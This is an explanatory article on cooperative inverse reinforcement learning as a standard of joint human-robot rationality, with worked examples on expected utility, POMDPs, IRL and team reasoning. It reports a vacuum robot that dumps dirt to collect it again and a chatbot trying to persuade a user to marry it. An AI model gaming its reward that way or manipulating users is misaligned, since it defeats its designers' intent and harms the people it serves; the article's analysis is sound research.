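# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a definition of rationality for human-AI systems, and its idealisations

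## Background: rational agents and goals the machine does not know

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person whose goal it does not fully know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a game in which a human and a robot share one score, but only the human knows what earns points. "Robot" here means any AI system. The paper presents the game as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting a machine to act on what people value. In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell called CIRL a definition of what it would mean for a human and a robot together to be rational. This would replace an older definition, in which a single agent is rational on its own and somebody has already supplied its goal.

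### Rational choice for a given goal

The older definition has a long history outside AI. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces it to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted. Antoine Arnauld brought in probability in the seventeenth century, and in the eighteenth Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with an inner measure of worth that he called utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then showed, in 1944, that anyone whose preferences obey certain consistency rules acts as if maximising expected utility. (One of the rules: whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z.)

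The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, staying dry with free hands 10, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 8 and 2, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. A helper who knew only how the walker ranks the outcomes could therefore give the wrong advice, because the right choice also depends on how much better one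 outcome is than another. The theory doesn't require utility to be selfish, so a machine can in principle maximise somebody else's.

AI researchers adopted this standard because they needed a notion of intelligence to build towards. In the 2019 Future of Life Institute interview *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, Hadfield-Menell says the field took its ideal, *homo economicus*, from economics.

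Most practical problems call for a sequence of decisions, and the usual model for these is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define an MDP by its states, actions, transition function and reward function. Russell and Norvig (2010), in the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, give a toy example that can illustrate these parts. A robot vacuum cleaner works on a floor of two squares, A and B, either of which may be dirty. A state is a full description of the situation, here the robot's position and the condition of each square, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The actions are Left, Right and Suck. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. With a new machine, Suck always cleans the square; with a worn one, it might work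 nine times in ten. The reward function R(s, a) gives the points for a single step, say one point for every square that is clean when the step begins. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a point earned t steps from now counts as γ^t points. Kaelbling and colleagues note that this is equivalent to the run having a constant 1 − γ chance of ending at every step. A policy is a rule that says what to do in each state, for example "if this square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other one". If the robot starts on A with both squares dirty, Suck always works, and γ is 0.9, this policy earns nothing on the first step, one point on each of the next two, and two points on every step afterwards, for a discounted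 total of 16.29. Cleaning A and then resting earns a discounted total of only 9.

The optimal policy has the highest expected total from every starting state. Its value V* satisfies the equation

V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) · V*(s′) ]

which puts the value of a state at the points available now plus the discounted value of wherever the best action leads. For a small problem a computer can start with V = 0 everywhere and apply the right-hand side over and over until the numbers settle.

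Rationality in this sense depends on expected results, so a rational agent can still get a bad outcome. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and dies when a cargo door falls on him from a passing airliner. His decision to cross was still rational, given what he knew.

### Belief, and a world partly out of view

An MDP assumes that the robot always knows which state it is in. Without that knowledge it needs a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the possibilities, and a way to revise the belief as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule supplies the revision. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

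P(H | E) = P(H) · P(E | H) / [ P(H) · P(E | H) + P(not H) · P(E | not H) ]

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to there being dirt in square B. Its sensor reports dirt 80% of the time when dirt is there and 10% of the time when it is not. One report of dirt raises the probability to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 0.77, and a second independent report raises it to 0.96. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) summarises the rule as the product of the hypothesis's probability before the evidence and its power to predict that evidence. A hypothesis that starts at probability zero therefore stays at zero, whatever the robot sees.

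A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, builds this into planning. It adds to the MDP a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. From an old belief b, an action and an observation, the robot computes a new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / P(o | a, b)

where the sum runs over the old states s. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and it is the only one that looks different from the rest. The robot begins with equal belief in the other three and moves east, a move that works nine times in ten and otherwise carries it west. It does not see the goal. Its belief in cells one, two and four becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east and another failure to see the goal, the figures are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74,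 so the robot has become fairly confident that it is at the far end of the row, on the strength of having twice seen nothing.

Two features of POMDPs carry over into CIRL. First, the belief is a sufficient statistic, so once the robot has computed it correctly, knowing more about its past would not help it choose better. Second, actions that gather information are handled in the same way as actions that change the world. Stopping to ask the way takes time but provides information, and both effects are measured in expected reward when determining the optimal policy.

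All this uncertainty is about the world. Russell objects that AI researchers in the 1980s accepted that a machine would be unsure of the current state and the effects of its actions, but continued to assume that it knew its objective perfectly.

### When the given goal is the wrong one

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, described the danger much earlier, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He warns that before using a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to intervene, people need to be certain that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire", and not a colourful imitation of it. His example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open their paper with the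 warning, but the sentence before it in Wiener's article is even closer to their subject. There he writes that when two agencies foreign to each other pursue a common purpose, the results will disappoint if one has not fully conveyed that purpose to the other.

Even a reward that sounds reasonable can lead a rational agent to do something its designer doesn't want. If the vacuum cleaner is rewarded for the amount of dirt it cleans up, Russell and Norvig observe, it can clean up the dirt, dump it on the floor and clean it up again. (An earlier edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995), describes a clever agent that brings in a load of dirt every morning.) Suppose we add a Dump action to the two-square world and give the robot one point for each load of dirt it picks up, with γ still at 0.9. Cleaning both squares and stopping earns 1.81, while sucking up and dumping the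 dirt on square A forever earns 5.26. Under the earlier reward for clean floors, the robot would have earned 4.74 by repeating this cycle and 16.29 by cleaning both squares and stopping. The dumping robot is perfectly rational by the standard of expected utility, and the fault lies in the reward function.

Russell and Norvig's remedy is to reward the state of the world one wants, a clean floor, instead of the behaviour one expects to produce it. This is good advice, but it leaves the designer with decisions to make even when the robot has only two squares to clean. The designer must decide whether the robot should lose points for noise or for using electricity. Steady, mediocre cleaning and energetic cleaning with long breaks can also produce the same average cleanliness, so the designer has to decide which the household would prefer. Russell concludes more generally that maximising one's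 own objective is a fair account of rationality in people, who have objectives of their own, but that it was a mistake to apply it to machines, whose objectives someone else has to write down completely and correctly.

Economists study a related difficulty, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee who has desires of his own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the machine as having no desires of its own, so misalignment arises entirely because the person knows something that the machine does not; if anyone could state the right reward function, programmers could simply install it.

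Russell accepts that a machine unsure of its goal needs no new theory when no further evidence about the goal can arrive, because it can average the candidate reward functions and maximise the average. When evidence can arrive, averaging ignores the value of obtaining it. Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to its owner wanting coffee and 0.4 to her wanting tea, where the right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. On the averaged reward, coffee is worth 6 and tea 4, so the robot makes coffee. But if it can wait a minute, which reduces the reward by 1, and see which tin she takes from the shelf, it can expect 9. The averaged reward function gives the robot no reason to wait, because under it there is nothing left to find out about the goal.

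### Learning the goal from behaviour

Inferring what someone wants from which tin they take off a shelf is a small case of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a problem that goes back to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). An IRL algorithm takes observed behaviour and searches for the reward function that the behaviour maximises, which is the reverse of planning, where an algorithm takes a reward function and produces behaviour. IRL assumes that the person acts optimally, or nearly so.

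Behaviour alone seldom determines a person's reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, use the term degeneracy for the existence of a large set of reward functions that all make the same behaviour optimal. Someone who cleans square A and then square B may care about clean floors, or she may care about the amount of dirt collected, if she has no way to dump it. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell choose among the candidates by preferring reward functions under which the observed policy is clearly better than the alternatives. Later researchers put a prior distribution over reward functions and applied Bayes' rule, which treats the person's goal as another hidden quantity, like the dirt in square B.

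This suggests a simple plan for alignment, in which a robot watches people, infers their reward function and then acts on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in the plan. The first is that, taken literally, it has the robot adopt the inferred reward function as its own. A robot that inferred from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee would then try to get coffee for itself. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Hadfield-Menell adds the example of a robot that watches its owner's morning routine and then washes its own face, when she would like it to make her coffee while she washes hers. This flaw is easy to fix. The robot's objective should always be to maximise reward for the human, and learning about her reward function helps it do so.

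Hadfield-Menell calls this a minor tweak, at least formally. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) sees the same fault on a larger scale in language models. He argues that because people have goals, training a system to imitate them is likely to give it similar goals, which it then pursues for itself. His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it. If he is right, missing information is not the only source of misalignment in systems built this way, and they differ less from the wayward employee than the 2016 paper suggests.

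The other flaw is harder to repair. IRL assumes that the person is doing the task efficiently, and efficient behaviour often teaches poorly. Someone practised at making coffee goes straight to the tin and the machine and finishes in a couple of minutes. A robot watching does not learn where the spare coffee is kept, or what to do about a pot left too long on the heating plate. Someone who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is. The robot might ask about the steam button or make a pot under supervision. Standard IRL allows for none of this. In effect, as Hadfield-Menell puts it on AXRP, it assumes that the person does not know the robot is watching. People who know they are being watched tend to behave differently, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that they can have good reason to, because acting as if alone is in general not the best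 way to teach.

Treating the goal as a hidden part of the state does not remove this second flaw. In 2014, Fern and colleagues modelled a robot assistant's planning problem as a POMDP in which the human's goal was the hidden variable. But they treated the human as part of the environment, to be observed and predicted by the robot, so the model could not represent her incentive to teach. CIRL makes her a second decision-maker, who chooses her actions knowing that the robot will learn from them.

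Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, all at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed CIRL and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2016. Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, traces the work to the start of his second year, when his adviser returned from a year's sabbatical and suggested that they change research direction entirely, towards AI safety. The wider class of games in which a robot helps a human whose goal it does not fully know is now called assistance games. Russell treats that as a new name for CIRL, while Hadfield-Menell reserves "CIRL" for the simplest case, the smallest extension of an MDP that has two players and a reward function known to only one of them.

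## The human and the robot judged as one decision-maker

Hadfield-Menell came to see CIRL as a definition of rationality only some time after co-writing the 2016 paper on it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he recalls having great difficulty explaining what the paper was meant to represent. In the explanation he settled on, AI researchers who adopted *homo economicus* treated the machine as the agent and asked how well it pursued its goal, a standard he calls individual rationality. He instead treats the person and the machine together as the agent.

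Hadfield-Menell bases his argument on how people build AI systems. In theory, a robot that learns to vacuum a room has an objective and optimises it, but in practice a designer writes down an objective, picks an algorithm, looks at the resulting behaviour, and changes the objective or the algorithm, repeating the process until the robot does what she had in mind. Researchers usually reserve the name "AI" for the last stage of this loop. Graduate students learn the skills needed for the rest from one another, and papers seldom describe them. He concludes that it makes no sense to ask how well a system is doing without also asking how its designer instructed it and what information she gave it.

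The argument is stronger because a robot can correct a wrong model of physics by pushing things and seeing what happens, but it can't discover in this way that its designer gave it the wrong objective. A vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt in order to collect it again will never observe anything that counts against its reward function. Only the designer can notice the mistake, and researchers leave her out when they evaluate the machine alone.

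### The game and its standard

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a tuple M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. A version of the earlier coffee-or-tea example illustrates these elements. A woman wants one of the two drinks and takes a tin down from the shelf. Her robot sees which tin she took and makes a drink.

- S is the set of world states. Here there are four: no tin on the counter, the coffee tin on the counter, the tea tin on the counter, and a drink served.
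- Aᴴ is the set of the human's actions: take down the coffee tin or the tea tin.
- Aᴿ is the set of the robot's actions: make coffee or make tea.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of the next state, given the present state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. Here θ is either "coffee" or "tea".
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward. The right drink earns 10 and the wrong one nothing. Taking down the tin she doesn't want costs 1, because she has to put it back.
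- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters. The chance that she wants coffee is 0.6.
- γ is the discount factor, which can be 1 in so short a game.

The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from P₀. The human sees θ and the robot does not, though both know P₀. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The world then moves to a new state according to T, while θ stays fixed. The robot's policy depends only on the history of states and actions, so the robot doesn't see the rewards it receives. If it did, it could often work out θ from them alone.

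In the general definition, the players choose their actions simultaneously. In the drinks example, only the human's action matters at the first step and only the robot's at the second. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell describes the players as taking turns, with the person going first. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot likewise sees the human's action before choosing its own at every step.

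A policy for the human, πᴴ, turns the history and θ into an action. A policy for the robot, πᴿ, has only the history to work with. The value of a pair of policies is the total discounted reward it can expect, averaged over the starting states and values of θ that chance might draw:

V(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

In CIRL, the standard for judging a human and a robot is the optimal joint policy, the pair of policies with the highest value. In the drinks example, each player has four possible rules, so there are sixteen pairs.

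| | Robot makes the drink in the tin | Robot makes the other drink | Robot always makes coffee | Robot always makes tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the tin she wants | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| She takes the other tin | −1 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| She always takes the coffee tin | 5.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| She always takes the tea tin | 3.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The best pair earns 10, as much as a robot that had known θ from the start. The game's rules don't require the human to inform the robot or the robot to pay attention to her, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward is enough to make teaching and learning worthwhile. Because the reward is averaged over possible tastes, an optimal pair may serve a rare taste badly if that is necessary to serve the common ones well.

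### An imagined coordinator

Sixteen pairs are easy to list, but the search is harder in a longer game because the value of any rule for one player depends on the rule the other follows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this difficulty with a method from control theory. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) imagine a coordinator who knows everything the players know in common, but none of their private information. The coordinator gives each player a prescription, which is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the player might privately know. The players then apply their prescriptions to their private information.

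Their smallest example has two controllers, each choosing between two actions. Both see one common signal, and each also sees one private signal. Every signal takes two values, so a controller can face four combinations of signals and has 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies, which makes 256 pairs of strategies. The coordinator already knows the common signal when it issues prescriptions, so for each value of that signal a controller has only 2² = 4 possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs. The two values can be dealt with separately, so the coordinator compares 32 pairs instead of 256.

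CIRL suits this method well because only the human has private information, θ. The coordinator's prescription for the robot is therefore just an action, while its prescription for the human is a rule from θ to an action, such as "if you want coffee, take down the coffee tin; if you want tea, take down the tea tin". The coordinator has to settle its plan before she sees θ. The players can therefore agree in advance on how she will express what she wants, but that agreement cannot depend on θ.

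From the coordinator's point of view this is a POMDP with a single decision-maker. The hidden state consists of the world state and θ. The coordinator's action is a prescription for the human together with an action for the robot, and its observation is what she then does and where the world moves. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) = b(θ) · P(aᴴ | θ, prescription) / Σ b(θ″) · P(aᴴ | θ″, prescription)

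where the sum runs over all the possible parameters θ″. In the drinks example the belief in coffee starts at 0.6. If the prescription was to take the tin she wants and she takes the coffee tin, the belief rises to 1. If the prescription was to take the coffee tin whatever she wants, the same action leaves it at 0.6. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* singles this out as a distinctive feature of assistance games. How far an action should change the robot's mind depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else.

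Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper states the result. For any CIRL game there is a single-actor POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, and for every pair of policies in the game there is a policy in the POMDP that earns the same total reward. The drinks example has 4 × 2 = 8 hidden states. In a general problem with two partly informed players, the hidden state must also include everything each player has privately observed, and that record grows with every step. In CIRL the only private observation is θ, which the human makes once, at the start. (The POMDP can still be very hard to solve, partly because the coordinator has so many prescriptions to choose from.)

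It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief about θ, although the human also uses θ itself. The robot does not need to store how it reached that belief. The human needs to know the robot's belief, and she can work it out because she has seen everything the robot has seen and started from the same P₀.

The theorem makes precise Hadfield-Menell's larger box, which treats the human and the robot as one agent. If they follow an optimal joint policy, they do as well as a single rational agent with two bodies whose only limitation is that the robot half can't observe the goal. Expected reward is still the standard of rationality, but it applies to the pair.

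### A standard without a method

Defining the best pair of strategies does not provide a way to produce it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish computing the optimal pair from "solving" a CIRL game, because a real robot must also cope with not knowing which strategy its human is following. The coordinator's plan could be carried out only if somebody could program both players, which they call clearly infeasible, though they think the calculation might help in training people to be better teachers. CIRL is easy to mistake for an algorithm because the same paper offers an approximate algorithm for one kind of CIRL game.

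The optimal pair is also not a prediction of what people will do. Hadfield-Menell said on the AXRP podcast that equilibria in CIRL need careful interpretation, because nobody controls the human's policy, which is limited by biology, training and upbringing. He does think that practised users drift towards good responses, as when someone avoids clicking on an item because the recommender system would offer more like it. But he describes an assistance game as mainly a way to score any human strategy and robot strategy together, by how well the pair does under given assumptions about the environment and the possible goals.

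He said in the same 2021 conversation that merely designing a system as the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. A system powerful enough to cause one would need to keep track of its uncertainty about people's goals, and he thought the inference methods of the time could not do this. He expected more modest benefits from building such uncertainty into ordinary systems. The 2016 paper had ended more hopefully, with a call for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose". The definition alone does not guarantee convergence, because a human-robot pair can fall short of the optimum indefinitely.

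Hadfield-Menell mostly wants to use the standard to compare alignment proposals. In one proposal, called debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he treats debate as committing the human to a strategy of judging and the machines to a strategy of arguing. One can then ask how well that pair of strategies would perform compared with a different pair under the same assumptions, and which mistakes would harm its performance most. When the interviewer suggested that CIRL subsumes such proposals, he said this was not quite right and that CIRL gave him a way to compare them.

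### The best pair and a merely stable pair

One pair of strategies in the drinks table earns less than the best pair, but neither player can improve on it by changing strategy alone. Suppose the robot makes whichever drink is not in the tin. The human's best response is then to take down the tin she doesn't want, which earns 9, since taking the one she wants would earn 0. As long as she does that, the robot does best by continuing to make the other drink. Game theorists call two strategies that are best responses to each other a Nash equilibrium. The optimal pair, which earns 10, is also an equilibrium, because the players share the reward and no change can raise it, so optimality is a stricter test than equilibrium.

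Philosophers and economists have studied this gap in a simpler game called Hi-Lo. Gold, in *Team Reasoning*, gives it these payoffs, which both players receive:

| | Other player: high | Other player: low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2 | 0 |
| **Low** | 0 | 1 |

Almost everyone sees that both players should choose high, and in experiments the overwhelming majority do. Yet standard game theory doesn't imply that they should. In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden trace the difficulty to the question each player asks in the theory, "What should I do?" The answer depends on what she expects of the other player. If she thinks the other will choose high with probability p, then high is worth 2p to her and low is worth 1 − p, so she should choose high only if p is above one third. The rules of the game don't determine p. Knowing that the other player is rational doesn't help, because the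 other player faces the same problem, and if both expect low, then low is the rational choice for both. The same problem arises with larger stakes, as in a version by the economist Michael Bacharach, quoted in *What Is Team Reasoning?*, in which matching on A pays each player £100 and matching on B pays £1.

Control theorists run into the same gap when they optimise one player at a time. Nayyar and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which starts with a guessed strategy for every player and replaces each in turn with the best response to the rest, until nobody can improve alone. They call the result person-by-person optimal and warn that in general it is not the best overall. In the drinks example, the procedure reaches 10 if it starts with a robot that always makes coffee. The human responds by taking the tin she wants, and the robot responds by making the drink in the tin. If the robot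 begins by making the other drink, the procedure stops at 9.

Bacharach and Robert Sugden, working separately, proposed that people get out of Hi-Lo by asking "What should we do?" In Bacharach's words, as *What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes them, a person who team reasons "works out the best possible feasible combination of actions" for the whole team, and then does her part in it. Applied to a CIRL game, that combination is the optimal joint policy. (If several combinations are equally good, team reasoning doesn't say which to choose, and the two players need some other way to coordinate.)

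Bacharach and Sugden disagree about how somebody comes to reason as part of a team. Bacharach thinks it is a psychological process triggered by features of the situation, while Sugden thinks it is a choice, which a person needs some assurance that the others have made too. Gold reports that neither thinks expected utility can justify the move to team reasoning. Every goal is some agent's goal, so until we have settled who the agent is, we have no goal by which to judge who it should be. This is a problem for Hadfield-Menell's treatment of the human and the robot as one decision-maker, because the theory of rational choice cannot by itself justify it.

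The difficulty is less serious in CIRL than elsewhere. The human and the robot share the same reward, so treating them as one decision-maker doesn't change what counts as success, and neither has to sacrifice anything for the team. Designers can also build the robot to do its part in the best pair of strategies. But the human still needs Sugden's assurance. If she has reason to think that her robot makes whatever is not in the tin, taking down the tin she wants is a mistake, even if that action is part of the best pair of strategies.

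### Teammates, employees and assistants

A pair of this kind is a team in the sense Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner defined in 1972. In their model, as Maskin (2001) describes it in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*, several people each receive a private signal about the state of the world, and a rule turns all the signals into actions. Team theorists usually assume that everyone wants the same thing, and they ask how the members should communicate when communication uses up resources. A CIRL game is a team of two in which the human's signal is θ itself and the robot has no private signal. The human communicates by acting, and the equivalent loss is any reward she gives up by choosing an informative action over the one with the highest immediate reward.

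Incentive theory studies cases where this assumption fails. Maskin illustrates the principal–agent model with a worker who can work or shirk. Working costs her 1/8 and produces an output of 2 half the time and nothing otherwise. Shirking always produces nothing. Her employer sees the output but not the effort, so on a flat wage she has no reason to work. She will work only if her pay after a good result exceeds her pay after a bad one by at least 1/4, since she collects the difference only half the time. With payments of 3/4 and 1/4 she works, and the expected payoffs are 1/2 for the employer and 3/8 for the worker. If she also dislikes risk, the uneven pay itself makes her worse off, and no single contract achieves the best outcome.

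A robot in a CIRL game would do this job without pay because it shares the employer's reward function. But it might not know which product the employer wants, and no wage scheme supplies that knowledge.

An earlier model, closer to CIRL, treats the human as part of the environment. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) calls it a hidden-goal MDP. The assistant and the user take turns. The problem description includes the transition function, the rewards and the user's policy π, which gives the probability of each action for each state and goal. This policy "need not be optimal in any sense", and only the assistant optimises.

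With S for the states and G for the goals, the hidden-goal MDP becomes a POMDP over S × G, which is the same size as the coordinator's POMDP in CIRL. The two models differ only in that the assistant finds the best response to the human it has, while the coordinator also chooses the human's rule. If the woman in the drinks example always takes down the coffee tin, an ideal assistant in the hidden-goal model makes coffee every time and the pair earns 5.6. Nothing in that model shows that this is a poor result, but it is 4.4 points below the CIRL optimum, which the pair could have reached if her habit had been more informative.

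The hidden-goal model has a practical advantage in return, because developers can estimate π from what people actually do. Fern and colleagues first assume that the user is close to rational, then revise that assumption as data come in. In tests, assistants built this way substantially reduced users' effort in two simple computer games with human players and in a program that predicts which folder a computer user is trying to reach and offers shortcuts. CIRL's standard can't be applied to a product as directly, because it also optimises the person's behaviour, which developers don't control.

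### Which partner is at fault

A single score for two players can hide which of them is responsible for it. In the drinks table, a woman who takes the tin she wants and a robot that makes the other drink score 0 together, although her strategy is part of a pair that scores 10 and the robot's is part of a pair that scores 9. Hadfield-Menell makes the general point on AXRP, where he compares the human to an encoder and the robot to a decoder. If the two use different codes, he says, there is no limit on how badly the robot may perform. If a user blamed the robot and its manufacturer blamed the user, neither could use the score to show that the other was at fault.

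One reply is to compare each player with the part assigned to it in the optimal pair. Where there is only one such pair, this comparison shows that the woman did her part and the robot did not. But it is of little use when she can't do her part. If she confuses the tins because of poor eyesight, a robot that makes the other drink is doing what it should, although the optimal pair assigns it the opposite rule.

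A second reply is to hold one player fixed and see how much the other could have gained. If a woman always reaches for the coffee tin and her robot always makes tea, they earn 3.6, which is 6.4 short of the optimum. With her habit fixed, the best robot would raise their total to 5.6, so the robot accounts for 2 points of the loss and she accounts for the other 4.4. With the robot's habit fixed, she could raise the total only to 4, so she accounts for 0.4 and the robot for 6. The division of blame depends on which player we hold fixed, and CIRL provides no reason to prefer either choice.

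The reason to fix the human's policy first has to come from outside the game, and usually there is one. Designers can change the robot but can't do much about the human, so it makes sense to take her policy as given and judge the robot as a response to it, as Fern and colleagues do. The objection is therefore correct about CIRL's score, which measures the loss of the pair. Attributing part of that loss to the robot requires a second measure. Hadfield-Menell could answer that the human's part of the loss, which we would miss if we judged the robot alone, is still worth knowing about because a designer may be able to reduce it by giving her a better way to instruct the robot.

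### Whether there are two players to begin with

A deeper objection is that CIRL treats the human and the robot as separate players, each with its own set of actions, who affect each other only through those actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents of this sort "dualistic", because they stand outside their environment and interact with it only through defined inputs and outputs. Its main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reasoner, but it finds the same assumption throughout the leading theories of rational agency. Real agents are smaller than the world they act in and are made of the same kind of parts. The environment may even contain copies of an agent, in which case the agent's inputs and outputs are no longer clearly distinct.

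Everyday cases can blur the line between Aᴴ and Aᴿ. Suppose a woman writes a letter with software that proposes the end of each sentence. She accepts about half the proposals, sometimes without reading them closely. The accepted words are partly her action and partly the machine's, and only her part is evidence about what she wants to say. Anyone modelling this as CIRL must assign the words to one player, or divide them between the two, before the robot can update any belief.

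When Lucas Perry, the Future of Life Institute interviewer, suggested that work on embedded agency might subsume CIRL, Hadfield-Menell agreed that it was the approach hardest to fit into his framework. He said he did not know what an agent is, or what being one means in the physical world. He felt able to say that some strategy governs how a system behaves, but he was wary of building in further assumptions. He did not fully understand which assumptions the embedded agency researchers were making or how those assumptions related to the systems people would build.

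This modest reply leaves Hadfield-Menell free to treat the boundary as a modelling choice. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) partly supports him. It argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. When a person uses a stick, for example, we may count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings. On this view, there is no single correct boundary that he has missed. But the paper also points out that the optimal policy can change with the boundary. Anyone who calls a human and a robot jointly rational must therefore explain why the boundary belongs around both. Hadfield-Menell justifies it on practical grounds, since the usual boundary excludes the person who chose the goal and who alone can correct it.

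This argument supports treating the human and the robot as one decision-maker better than it supports the sharp division between them that Theorem 1 needs. The theorem requires θ to be the only thing that one player knows and the other does not. If the robot has a sensor that the human doesn't know about, or has secretly read her letters, she can no longer work out what it believes. The hidden state must then include the robot's private observations, and the current state and the robot's belief about θ may no longer be enough for the two to play well together.

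## How much the human can tell the robot about the goal

A robot can play its part in a CIRL game perfectly and still not learn what the human wants, because she may have no way of telling it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell lists an "information bottlenecking" between the two players among the model's assumptions, and regards it as fundamental to value alignment. He also mentions information asymmetry, which means that the human knows θ and the robot doesn't. The bottleneck is a separate limit, in that the robot can learn about θ only through the human's actions, and the actions available to her are limited.

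In the drinks example, the asymmetry does no harm, because the woman has two possible tastes and can signal each with a different tin. Now suppose she is equally likely to want coffee, tea or cocoa, the shelf holds only two tins, and taking down either one carries no penalty. The robot can make all three drinks, but it sees one of only two actions, so it can respond with at most two different drinks. Because of this bottleneck, it gets the drink right at best two times in three and earns 6.67 on average, whereas a robot that knew her preference would earn 10.

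Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a repeated game of this kind. The human's preference may change from round to round, and the robot sees only which of a fixed set of actions she takes. They treat the robot's policy as a list of pairs, each with a human action and the robot's response to it. In each round, the human picks the pair that best suits her current preference. Adding a pair to a list never helps more than adding it to a shorter list contained in that one, so extra actions bring diminishing returns. With three possible drinks, a third tin would add another 3.33 and a fourth would add nothing.

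"Information bottleneck" is also the name of a machine-learning method due to Naftali Tishby. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) describes that line of work as studying how to discard irrelevant information while keeping what a task needs, and contrasts it with the capacity of the channel between people and an AI system. An engineer using Tishby's method chooses to compress, for instance by reducing a photograph to the features that help identify the animal in it. In CIRL, the limit on what the human can tell the robot is imposed by the situation, and removing it could help both players.

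### Facts and values

A robot can learn a great deal on its own, but knowledge of θ has to come through a narrow channel. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell distinguishes "objective information", about how the world will unfold under different actions, from "normative information", about how to value the results. A robot can collect objective information by experiment. Hadfield-Menell's example is a pattern of neuron spikes in his own brain that reliably predicts what he will do next. An observer could establish what the spikes cause. But they might be the anticipation of ice cream, and so part of a goal, or they might trigger a tic that he dislikes and can't stop. The observations fit both accounts, and the observer can't tell which is right without some assumption about how his behaviour relates to what he values.

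A robot can still learn something about values by looking around. Hadfield-Menell mentions work by Rohin Shah that infers people's preferences by assuming they had already arranged the world to suit themselves when the robot was switched on. An unbroken vase in a busy hallway, for example, suggests that people have been taking care to walk round it. CIRL can represent such evidence, because P₀ can link the starting state to θ. The evidence comes from people's past actions, though, and is only as good as the assumption that they arranged things as they like them.

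Better sensors and faster computers give a robot more objective information but do little to widen the normative channel. Hadfield-Menell thinks much of the concern about existential risk from AI comes from a gut feeling about this imbalance. He attributes the limit mainly to human cognition. To specify a system fully, a person would have to decide what it should do in response to every observation it could receive, and nobody can think through all of them. He says strange situations are especially hard because he would have to experience them, or find an analogy, before he knew what he wanted in them.

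### What each message is worth

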